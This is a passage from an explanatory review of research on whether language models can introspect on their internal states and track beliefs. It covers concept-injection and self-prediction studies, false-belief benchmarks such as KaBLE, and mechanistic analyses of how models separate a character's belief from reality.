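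Lindsey himself suggests that the mechanism may detect anomalies, and Macar and colleagues describe their circuit the same way. Zou and colleagues reply that an anomaly detector can be introspective if the anomaly is inside the network and the report depends on it in the right way. Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "introspective". The factual question is whether models have a detector specifically for internal changes. Trials by Singh and colleagues suggest that, on yes-or-no questions, they do not.

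In the ten-position experiment, the models rarely located the concept words when Zou and colleagues substituted them for the candidate tokens without an injection. Accuracy was also below chance with random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors. The mechanism in these models therefore seems to detect meaningful directions in activation space that don't fit the text at that position, rather than responding to any word that stands out or any large disturbance.

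### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

Another way to test self-knowledge is to compare a model's predictions about itself with an outsider's, as Kadavath and colleagues did with two similar models. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model could predict it. However, models were poor at predicting properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not carry over well to related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

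This is evidence that a model has privileged access, though perhaps not to a description of its own states. A model can predict its own answer by running much of the computation that produces the answer and reporting a property of the result. Singh and colleagues note that such a simulation would explain the advantage, and Lindsey prefers to call the ability self-modelling.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on what they know about language, including grammar. A model's implicit judgement of a sentence can be measured by the probability it gives to the words. If a model has privileged access to these judgements, then when it is asked which of two sentences is better, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than those of another, very similar model. A model predicts similar models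 well and is most similar to itself, but the study found no advantage beyond what this similarity explained.

The two results are compatible because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. Kadavath and colleagues' result falls between them, since their models had little advantage in predicting themselves even after training. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (the probabilities with which they choose their responses) without such training. It uses a new benchmark meant to rule out both outside inference and written self-simulation, but its results vary across models and tasks.

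A model may also be able to predict a label calculated from its activations without having privileged access to them. In a method by Ji-An and colleagues, the experimenter sorts sentences into two groups by the activations they cause, shows the model some sentences with their group labels, and asks it to label new ones. Llama 3.1 8B can do this to some extent. But Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did as well or better using the input's word vectors, before any layer had processed them. When they used a grouping unrelated to the sentences' meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

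Models may also be able to report tendencies they acquired in training. Lindsey describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained GPT-4o to make choices using random weights for different attributes, such as the features of a product. The model could then report these weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices. Since the weights were random, an outsider could not have guessed them from the question. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be retrieving stored facts about itself instead of monitoring a decision as it happens.

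### Which states a model can put into words

Claude can sometimes name an injected concept, but it could not describe how it had added two numbers. One explanation is that only some of a network's internal states are available to the parts that produce reports. *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) examines which representations a model can put into words. The title refers to the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of the human mind, in which a limited amount of information enters a shared workspace that many specialised processes can use, while other processing continues but cannot be reported. If models work similarly, the intermediate steps of an addition might stay outside the workspace even though the answer enters it.

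The injection experiments also suggest that models' access to their own activations is selective. When Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, the model detected 242 of them in at least 32% of trials and the rest less often. A concept's position along the main direction separating these two groups had a correlation of 0.61 with how directly its vector favoured the concept's name as an output. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

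The size of the disturbance does not explain most of this difference. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that models located well with those they located poorly. In the gate heads, the main change was only 1.1 to 1.2 times larger for the well-located concepts, but the heads read it 1.2 to 1.8 times more strongly. A large internal change can therefore have little influence on the report.

A model can also hold a concept without expressing it. When Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, its activations in later layers moved towards the aquarium vector, but the effect was gone by the final layer. The activations still moved measurably, but less, when he told it not to think about aquariums.

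### A state, or a representation of a state

None of these studies directly shows that a model meets Lindsey's fourth criterion, as he acknowledges of his own study. To explain what is missing, Singh and colleagues compare ordinary programs, which use the values in their memory, with reflective programs, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A transformer uses its activations in everything it does, including judging whether a film review is positive, which nobody would call introspection. The gates in Gemma respond when many different concepts disturb the activations, but so would a simple rule that printed a warning whenever the activations became too large.

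Some models can detect and report a disturbance in their activations, and under favourable conditions they can also locate it, but they do neither reliably. They can only partly identify the content of the disturbance, and they have only a limited advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Nobody has yet shown that a model represents its own states as its own, or that it can reliably describe the steps of its computation.

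It is also unclear whether a model's ability to detect an injected vector is related to its ability to report states that arise naturally. Macar and colleagues warn that better detection may not lead to more reliable reports about other internal states, such as an intention to deceive. A model that detects an injected thought about bread may also still report its own uncertainty inaccurately, so its stated confidence needs separate testing.

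## False-belief stories and users who state a false belief

To predict what another agent will do, a network has to work from what that agent has observed, which may differ from what the network has observed. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet directly for this task, to predict the behaviour of other artificial agents from observations of them.

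### A network trained to predict other agents

Each agent was a small neural network that moved through a maze on a grid. It earned the most reward by first reaching a particular square, the subgoal, and then collecting its favourite of four coloured objects. It saw only the five-by-five block of squares around it, but it could remember what it had seen. ToMnet saw the whole maze, but it had to infer from an agent's behaviour which object the agent preferred and how far it could see.

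ToMnet has three parts, which learn together:

1. The character net reads a few of the agent's earlier attempts at other mazes and turns them into a vector that describes how this agent tends to behave.
2. The mental state net reads what the agent has done so far in the current maze and produces a second vector.
3. The prediction net combines both vectors with the current state of the maze and gives a probability for each possible next move.

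Rabinowitz and colleagues gave agents false beliefs by making the four objects trade places, in 10% of cases, at the moment an agent stepped on the subgoal. An agent that saw the swap changed course, but one that missed it carried on towards where it remembered its favourite object being.

The researchers then built a version of the Sally-Anne task. They led an agent past its favourite object to the subgoal, and measured how much a swap reduced the probability that it would turn back towards the object's old position:

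reduction = (probability without swap − probability with swap) / probability without swap

If the probability fell from 80% to 20%, for example, the reduction would be 75%. The agents' probability of turning back fell sharply when the swap happened in view and stayed the same when it happened out of view. ToMnet's input included every swap, but it predicted this pattern correctly, even for agents it had not been trained on. Its predictions were less clear-cut than the agents' behaviour because it assigned some probability to distant swaps affecting them.

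ToMnet made much the same predictions when its training contained no swaps, so it can't have copied them from examples of agents acting on false beliefs. It could have learned a simpler rule, that changes far from an agent don't affect its next move, but that rule wouldn't explain why ToMnet also predicted that agents would eventually correct their course after a swap they had not seen. Rabinowitz and colleagues don't attribute the results to the architecture, which they call very straightforward. They conclude that a network can learn to allow for false beliefs just by watching competent agents with a limited view.

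In a further experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports. ToMnet learned that agents with a narrower view report more false beliefs. The reports were a readout of the agents' memory, much like the output of a probe, and did not influence the agents' actions. The researchers doubt that this method would work outside the grid, because it needs direct access to other agents' beliefs during training and nobody could train a network on beliefs about every aspect of the world. ToMnet also needs a lot of training data, which *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists among its limitations.

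### One story and its alteration

Language models learn about beliefs less directly, from text in which people describe what others think and do. In 2023 and 2024, researchers disagreed about whether this is enough for the models to track a character's beliefs.

Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of forty false-belief tasks. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the tasks for the study, so GPT-4 could not have memorised their wording. A task counted as solved only if the model also correctly answered matching stories in which the character's belief was true. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) put GPT-4's result at about the level of six-year-old children.

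James Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a collection of established tests. It did as well as people on false beliefs, and better than people on irony and other non-literal language. Critics objected that GPT-4's training data probably included these tests. According to Keller and Eisenmann, Z. Chen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by writing new tests, and GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on all of them.

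Tomer Ullman (2023) raised a different objection by making small changes to familiar stories. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes the bag contains chocolate. In Ullman's version, the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn and the label should no longer mislead her. GPT-3.5 often passed the original stories and failed the altered ones.

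The table shows how three rules for answering would do on the two versions.

| Rule | Opaque bag | Transparent bag |
|---|---|---|
| Name what is in the bag | Popcorn (wrong) | Popcorn (right) |
| Name what is on the label | Chocolate (right) | Chocolate (wrong) |
| Work out what she can see and infer her belief | Chocolate (right) | Popcorn (right) |

A right answer about the opaque bag rules out the first rule but not the second. Unless the story is new, the model could also have answered from memory. Right answers about both bags rule out both rules. GPT-3.5's errors look like the result of following the second rule or recalling the original story. Kosinski's result is compatible with Ullman's because it concerns a later model. GPT-4 probably didn't rely on one fixed rule, since it succeeded on new stories with matching controls, but it failed a quarter of the tasks.

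Even a wrong answer about the transparent bag doesn't show that a model can't represent beliefs. A model that has learned only from text may not infer that people can see into a transparent bag. It would then correctly infer the character's belief from a mistaken view of what the character sees. Keller and Eisenmann describe work by Pi and colleagues (2025), who stated such implications explicitly in Ullman's stories and found that many of the errors disappeared. This supports the explanation, but a model could also do better because the added sentence draws attention to the right answer. To exclude that possibility, a test has to control how often and how recently a story mentions each answer.

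### How much can a model learn from word statistics?

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used stories with such controls. In one, David stores wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home, and the story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the". In the matching version, David is present when Marta moves the wine, so the right answer changes from "garage" to "fridge".

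Each of the 12 stories had 16 versions, which varied whether the character saw the move, which place the text mentioned first, which it mentioned last, and whether the final sentence said where the character "thinks" the object is or where the character "looks for" it. Every version mentioned both places twice.

Trott and colleagues gave these 192 passages to 41 open models from five families. For each passage, they calculated the log odds, which are the logarithm of the first place's probability minus the logarithm of the second's. If a model gives "garage" 6% and "fridge" 2%, the log odds are ln 3 ≈ 1.1. A model is sensitive to what David knows if its log odds are reliably higher when he misses the move than when he sees it.

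A model can be sensitive to what David saw and still answer badly. Suppose its log odds for "garage" are 1.1 when David misses the move and 0.7 when he sees it. The log odds are correctly higher when he misses it, but both values are above zero, so the model favours "garage" in both cases and is right in only one of them. Such a model resembles a classifier that ranks its answers well but is badly calibrated.

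Of the 41 models, 14 (34%) were sensitive to what the character knew. The models' average accuracy was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters did best, at 74.5%. The 613 people who each read one passage were right 82.7% of the time. With only 12 stories, the statistical test may have missed some models that were only slightly sensitive.

Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning made a clear difference once the researchers accounted for size. They separately tested seven larger or more complex models, all of which were sensitive to the character's knowledge. The best of these, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, reached 73.4%, slightly less than the much smaller OLMo. Size helps, but this sample gives no reason to expect that size alone would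 close the gap with people.

Trott and colleagues also asked how much of people's behaviour the statistics of language could explain. They treated each model's log odds as a summary of what can be learned from text, and used them to predict people's answers. For every model, adding whether the character saw the move improved the prediction, which would not have happened if word statistics were the whole explanation. The best model's log odds accounted for only 26% of the variation in people's answers between passages.

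Word statistics did explain a smaller effect. Both people and models were more likely to name the old location after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the". The effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range found in the models. Writers often use "thinks" when a claim is doubtful or false, so a model can learn this association from text. Working out what David knows, by contrast, requires tracking who was where when the wine moved.

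These comparisons set only a lower limit on what models can learn from text. A stronger model might learn more from the same kind of data, and Trott and colleagues left out closed commercial models because their makers reveal too little about the training. The models tested also had to name a place immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

### Does GPT-4o have one theory or several?

Tests based on the stories above compare a language model's answers with what a person would say. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that this comparison doesn't test the essential feature of theory of mind, which is having a theory. The theory should be a single causal model that predicts behaviour from beliefs and desires, infers beliefs and desires from behaviour, and works in any setting. A language model could have such a theory even if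 its theory differed from the human one.

One test gave the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o a situation in which Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason has a belief about each that may be wrong. He likes both fruits or dislikes one of them. GPT-4o has to predict which container he will open. Nine combinations of contents, nine of beliefs and three possible desires make 243 cases. Jason's beliefs fully match the contents in only 27 of them, so a model that based its predictions on the actual contents instead of his beliefs would often be wrong.

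GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a simple set of rules for human reasoning, in which Jason weighs his beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always answered "box" would be right 85% of the time. Walking to the basket makes sense only if Jason thinks it has something he likes and the box doesn't, which happens in about 15% of cases. GPT-4o did agree better with the full rules than with always choosing the box, because it sometimes correctly predicted that Jason would walk to the basket.

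Muchovej and colleagues also moved the same problem to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, the genres are action and romance, and the character can't ask anyone what is showing. Every case has an exact counterpart in the fruit problem, so a model that applies a single theory should make similar predictions in both. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings had a correlation of 0.48. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the character's action and asked for the missing beliefs or desires, the correlation between settings was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires and 0.39 when the model inferred both at once.

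The two settings are not quite equivalent, though. Someone who would walk 50 steps to avoid oranges might not wait an extra 85 minutes to avoid a romance. An observer with a good theory of mind could therefore make different predictions in the two settings, so a correlation below 1 does not by itself show that the model lacks a general theory. The low correlation for desires is harder to explain this way.

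The last test stayed within one setting and asked whether GPT-4o's inferences fit its own predictions. Suppose Jason dislikes oranges, and GPT-4o gives these probabilities that he will walk to the basket:

- 5% if he thinks the box holds only apples
- 90% if he thinks it holds only oranges
- 5% if he thinks it holds both

If the three beliefs were equally likely beforehand and Jason walks to the basket, Bayes' rule gives a 0.90 / (0.05 + 0.90 + 0.05) = 90% probability that he thinks the box holds only oranges. When GPT-4o is asked what Jason believes, its answer should be close to that. A more lenient version only required GPT-4o to infer a belief from which it would have predicted the observed action.

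GPT-4o fell short on both versions in both settings. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated and that it has no consistent theory of mind. But failing to reach a near-perfect score doesn't show that the two are unrelated. The researchers also chose not to use people as a benchmark, so we don't know how consistent people would be when giving probabilities for hundreds of such cases. Still, the mismatch is evidence that GPT-4o doesn't use one causal model for both prediction and inference.

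The study covers only one model, which is now more than two years old. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to do similarly, but they did not test any. Newer models may well be better, at least when they can reason first. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour in economic games instead of using stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, they found that GPT-5 did about as well as people in one game and better in another.

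### When the false belief is the user's

Users of a model can also hold false beliefs. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user says he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction of the brain he believes people use. The correct answer is 10%, because the question is about his belief. According to Zou, ChatGPT would not acknowledge the belief and would instead explain that it is a myth.

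Correcting the user is often helpful, but it doesn't answer this question, and in some kinds of work the answer matters. A tutor has to know what a pupil has misunderstood before explaining it. A doctor treating mental illness may need to record a patient's false belief as evidence for the diagnosis. In law, an honest mistake differs from a lie. Suppose a witness believed a traffic light was green and a video shows it was red. If a program summarises her statement as "the light was red", or omits her belief because it was wrong, a lawyer loses information needed to judge whether she was lying.

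*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces KaBLE, a benchmark that tests how models handle facts, knowledge and belief. It starts from 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, such as history, medicine and mathematics. Half are true, and the other half are versions of these with a detail changed to make them false. The researchers used each sentence in 13 tasks, for a total of 13,000 questions. Some tasks ask whether the sentence is true. Others state that the user, or a third person such as Mary, believes it, and then ask whether that person believes it. The rest concern knowledge, including nested cases in which James knows that Mary knows something.

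The 2024 preprint covered 15 models, and the 2025 journal version covered 24. Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that the newer models in the journal version (GPT-4o and those released after it) were right about plain facts about 91% of the time, whether the sentence was true or false. When the user's sentence began with "I believe that", these models were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one. Older models were 38.6% less likely.

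Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief*, reports that GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% on the user's true beliefs and 64.4% on false ones. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored over 90% on true beliefs and 14.4% on false ones. Dolan also reports that changing the question from "Do I believe" to "Do I really believe" lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%.

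Newer models acknowledged 95% of false beliefs held by a third person, such as Mary, but only 62.6% of those held by the user. If the models could not distinguish beliefs from facts, they should have failed with Mary too. More probably, they correct the user's false statement instead of answering the question, whereas they cannot correct Mary because she is not in the conversation. Training that rewards factual accuracy and helpfulness would encourage such corrections, because users who state something false usually benefit from hearing that it is false.

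Zou interprets the failures as evidence that models lack a complete and consistent mental model of the user. He also warns that a model that builds a picture of its user may rely on stereotypes. The results for Mary suggest that at least some failures have a simpler cause, a wrong assumption about what the user is asking.

### Changing the verb and the instructions

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this second explanation. They gave ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families all 1,000 sentences in the KaBLE task about the user's own beliefs. They replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions, such as "suppose", "vaguely remember" and "am 80% confident". The models chose between "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable".

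With "believe", average accuracy was 28 percentage points higher on true sentences than on false ones. With "vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "seriously doubt", it reversed, and accuracy was 14 points lower on true sentences. The reversal would be explained if the models were checking whether the sentence is true. The right answer is "Yes" either way, because the question is only whether the user has the doubt. But a model that checks the fact will tend to answer "Yes" when the sentence is false, because the doubt is justified, and "No" when it is true.

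The user's stated certainty also mattered. When the user claimed to be between 0% and 80% confident, the five largest models acknowledged this at least 73% of the time, for both true and false sentences. At 100%, their accuracy on false sentences dropped by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model. Models seem more likely to correct a user who claims complete confidence in something false than one who is tentative.

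The models often checked the facts in their written reasoning. One sentence in the test claimed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Asked whether the user supposed this, Gemma 3 12B pointed out that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, and answered "No". In a sample of 9,000 replies, about 43% mainly checked the fact in this way. When the sentence was false, these replies were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others.

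That comparison doesn't prove that fact-checking causes the errors, since a difficult sentence might cause both. Nguyen and Salim therefore added a prompt instruction that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table gives average accuracy on false sentences, in percent.

| Expression | No instruction | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
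| Vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

All three instructions also included a reminder that the question was about the user's stated belief, which could itself have helped. The instruction permitting fact-checking added little besides this reminder, and it raised accuracy on the first row by 8.5 points. Forbidding fact-checking raised it by 32.4 points, so most of that improvement must have another source. Requiring fact-checking lowered accuracy despite the reminder, which is good evidence that checking the fact causes many of the errors.

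For the four verbs in the first row, adding one sentence that forbade fact-checking also raised accuracy on true sentences, from 86.2% to 94.5%. The accuracy gap between true and false sentences still shrank by nearly two thirds, from 37.9 to 13.8 points. For "vaguely remember", the gap shrank by a little under half.

The models differed greatly from one another. These are the results for "believe", again in percent.

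| Model | True sentences | False sentences | False, fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 25 | 66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92 | 35 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 96 |

Two of these models hardly have the problem, even without an instruction. The problem is severe in the largest Qwen model in the table, but the instruction nearly removes it. An application developer using such a model could fix much of the behaviour in the prompt.

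Nguyen and Salim also tried to reduce fact-checking by weakening the model's internal attention from the answer to the user's claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false sentences from 59% to 71%, while the model's ability to judge whether those sentences were true fell only from 83% to 80%. It made little difference or did harm in the other nine models, so this evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the instructions.

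High scores on this task are weak evidence that a model has represented the user's belief. The right answer is always "Yes", so a model that answers "Yes" whenever the question repeats the statement gets full marks without tracking the belief. The researchers moved "Yes" to different positions in the list of options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for agreeing. An instruction to stop checking facts might strengthen a preference for agreeing. Nguyen and Salim suggest that future work include questions such as "Do I not believe that?", where the right answer is "No".

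They tested no closed frontier models or multi-turn conversations. They also warn that someone could use the same instruction to suppress legitimate corrections. Forbidding fact-checking would be a poor solution for a tutor or a doctor in any case, because they need to understand the pupil's or patient's false belief and then correct it. KaBLE's multiple-choice format gives a model no credit for doing both.

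## How a language model keeps a character's belief apart from reality

A model's answers in KaBLE don't settle whether it tracks what the user believes, so researchers have looked for representations of beliefs in models' activations and altered them to see whether the answers change.

### Probes for two points of view

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used BigToM, a collection of short stories built from templates. In one story, the barista Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The experimenters added a statement about the pitcher's contents, ran the text through Mistral-7B-Instruct and recorded the activations of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained one linear probe to predict whether the statement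 is true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains | Is it true? | Would Noor think it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | Oat milk | No | Yes |

The last column is hard for a linear probe to predict. Knowing only the statement, or only whether Noor saw the swap, doesn't help, because each possible value goes with one "yes" and one "no". A linear probe that adds up separate evidence about the two can get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. To do better, the probe needs activations in which the model has already combined the two.

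Many heads, in all but the first layers, accurately predicted whether the statement was true. Most heads were no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Those heads therefore contain more than separate records of the milk and of what Noor saw.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether such information affects the model's answers. They trained more probes to distinguish all four combinations of truth and belief, and took the direction for the case where Noor believes something false. They added this direction to the activations of selected heads while the model answered questions about a character's belief. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the last column counts a story only if the model got both versions right.

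| Model | Change to the activations | Character sees the event | Character misses it | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B | Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | Belief direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek 7B | None | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Belief direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Mistral got both versions right almost twice as often. DeepSeek answered more of the false-belief questions correctly, but it got both versions right no more often than with a random direction, so the change may have done little more than make it favour the outdated answer.

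The direction also had some effect on other tasks. When Zhu and colleagues used it on questions about what an unaware character would do next, Mistral's accuracy rose from 30% to 40%. This suggests that the direction affects more than the wording of belief reports.

### Size, training and wording

Both models had 7 billion parameters and had gone through post-training. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) used the same stories to compare 12 models from the Pythia and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It trained its probes on the residual stream instead of on single attention heads.

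Even in the smallest Pythia, a probe could detect whether the statement was true with 95% accuracy. The character's belief was much harder to detect, with an accuracy of about 60% in the largest Pythia and 80% in the Llama with 13 billion parameters. Post-training raised this accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the Llama with 7 billion parameters but made little difference in the one with 70 billion. Llama 2 may have done better than Pythia because it was trained on nearly seven times as much text. The stories were also not in Pythia's training data, which is public, but they could have been in Llama 2's, because it was released after they were published.

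To check that the probes weren't succeeding just because they were flexible enough to fit any labels, Bortoletto and colleagues trained them on shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to chance. The probes also kept most of their original accuracy when the researchers reduced the activations to a much smaller set of numbers. Despite these controls, the probes could still be relying on a cue in the stories that only correlates with the character's belief.

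Accuracy for the character's belief depended on wording. It generally fell when the researchers inserted ten random tokens before the statement or added a second statement from an unrelated story. It also fell when they specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, which should have made the task clearer. Accuracy for the actual facts hardly changed. A model's record of what a character believes therefore seems much less stable than its record of what is true.

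Bortoletto and colleagues also corrected many wrong answers. They subtracted the average activations for incorrect completions of a story from those for correct completions, and added the difference to the model's activations while it answered. With this change, the chat version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama got both versions of a story right 91% of the time, up from 47%. When it had to infer a belief from a character's action, the figure rose from 31% to 87%.

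It is less clear whether the added vector represents a character's point of view, as the researchers suggest, because it also improved answers to control stories in which the event changes nothing relevant. In one such story, a musician starts to play while Noor makes the coffee, and Noor has no false belief. The vector may therefore just favour correct answers to this type of question.

### Labels that link a character to an object

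Probes can locate information about a belief, but they don't show how a model computes it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps of this computation in Llama-3-70B-Instruct using very simple stories. In one, Bob fills an opaque jar with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must answer questions such as "What does Bob believe the jar contains?" If Bob can't see what Carla does, the right answer to the same question about the cup is "unknown".

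When the model processes the word "beer", it can't yet know what the question will be. Prakash and colleagues found that it prepares for later questions much as a cloakroom does, where the same number goes on the coat and on the owner's ticket. They call this a lookback. For the question about Bob and the jar, it works as follows:

1. The activations at "Bob" and "jar" contain labels for their order in the story: first character and first object. Carla and the cup have the labels for second character and second object.
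2. Attention copies Bob's and the jar's labels to the position of "beer", which also has a label of its own, first contents. The three labels together link Bob, the jar and the beer.
3. The question mentions Bob and the jar, so copies of their labels also reach the last token. They match the copies at "beer", and attention brings back the label "first contents".
4. In later layers, the last token uses "first contents" to find "beer" and retrieve the word itself.

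The match in steps 3 and 4 uses ordinary attention. An attention head computes a vector at the current token and compares it with a vector from each earlier token. The better the two vectors match, the more information the head takes from that token.

The best evidence for this account is a patching experiment that uses two stories. The first is the story above, followed by a question about Carla's cup, so the answer is "coffee". In the second, Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea, and Bob then fills his jar with something else, so the answer to the same question is "tea". The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the model's run on the second story into its run on the first, one layer at a time.

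When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases, because by then the last token contained the word itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in the original story and doesn't occur in the second one. The label account predicts this, because in those layers the last token contains only "first contents", and the first contents in the original story are beer.

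Prakash and colleagues tested the earlier steps in a similar way. When they replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" with those from a run in which the two sentences came in the opposite order, the model answered with the other drink. This worked best in layers 33 to 38. They got the same effect in layers 20 to 34 by replacing the activations at the characters and objects, as long as they kept the activations at the drinks fixed.

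### Seeing what someone else does

The model needs a further step if the text adds that Bob can observe Carla. Bob then knows about the cup, and the right answer changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model also gives the sentence about observation a label, with one copy of the label at that sentence and another at the question. By matching the two copies, the model retrieves information about Carla and adds it to what Bob knows.

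To test this, they took activations from a story in which the character can observe the other and put them into one in which he can't. Replacing the activations at the observation sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Replacing those at the question and the answer worked only after layer 31. Replacing both at once worked from layer 10 onwards, including the layers where neither replacement worked alone. We would expect this if the label has two copies, because changing only one would stop them from matching. The results are consistent with the match retrieving Carla's order label, but stories with only two characters can't establish that.

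The researchers also found the lookbacks in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 405B. However, nobody in the stories about drinks holds a false belief. Bob either knows what is in a container or doesn't, and "What does Bob believe the jar contains?" has the same answer as "What did Bob put in the jar?" The first two lookbacks could therefore be a general way to track who did what. The lookback for observation is closer to theory of mind, because the model uses it to determine what Bob knows about something he didn't do. Prakash and colleagues also report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, which does contain false beliefs.

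### One slot and two switches

To track a character's false belief, a language model must keep two values for the same object. Given the text "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red.", a capable model continues "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used texts like this to study where in the network the two answers separate.

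The researchers looked for a subspace, a small set of directions in activation space. An experimenter can swap only the part of the activations that lies along these directions for the matching part from another run. An algorithm chose the directions for which this swap most reliably changed the model's answer to the one from the other run.

Steele and colleagues began at the position of the colour word. They ran one text in which Anna believes that the cup is blue and another in which she believes that it is red. When they copied a small subspace of the activations from the second run to the first, the model answered "red". They then tested the subspace they had found with questions about Anna's belief on questions about the real colour. It was 95% as effective there in Qwen2.5-14B and 89% in Mistral 7B. In OLMo 2 7B, the average over both directions of transfer was 87%, slightly below the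 range of 89–95% in their summary. The subspace therefore works like a slot for a colour, whether the colour is real or only believed.

The choice between belief and reality depends on a different subspace at the last token of the question. To test whether this subspace carries a colour, Steele and colleagues replaced its contents with those from a text about someone's belief about another object in a third colour, such as a green bowl. If the subspace carried a colour, the model would now call Anna's cup green, but it never did. Instead, a question that would normally have produced the real colour, red, produced the believed colour, blue, in every case. Copying from a text about a real colour had the opposite effect. The subspace therefore selects which of the two colours the model gives.

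The model also has separate switches for belief and reality. Using either switch in place of the other recovered at most 28% of the effect.

A search for directions that change a model's answer when manipulated can find some that the model doesn't normally use. Steele and colleagues therefore removed each switch from otherwise unaltered runs. In OLMo 2, removing the belief switch reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality switch reduced accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. These results are strong evidence that the model uses the switches.

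The division of labour may be less tidy than the paper's title suggests. In one Qwen model, a linear probe at the colour word distinguished believed colours from real ones perfectly in almost every layer. The activations carry this distinction somewhere other than in the slot. The switch must also rely on something that distinguishes Anna's colour from the real one. The information the probe found is an obvious candidate, but nobody has yet tested whether the switch uses it.

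### Stated and inferred beliefs

The text about Anna states her belief. In other texts, the model had to infer a character's belief from what the character saw. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. When Steele and colleagues changed the text so that Carol saw Ben instead, the model's answer changed in about 99% of cases. When a text already stated the belief, adding a sentence about who saw what made almost no difference.

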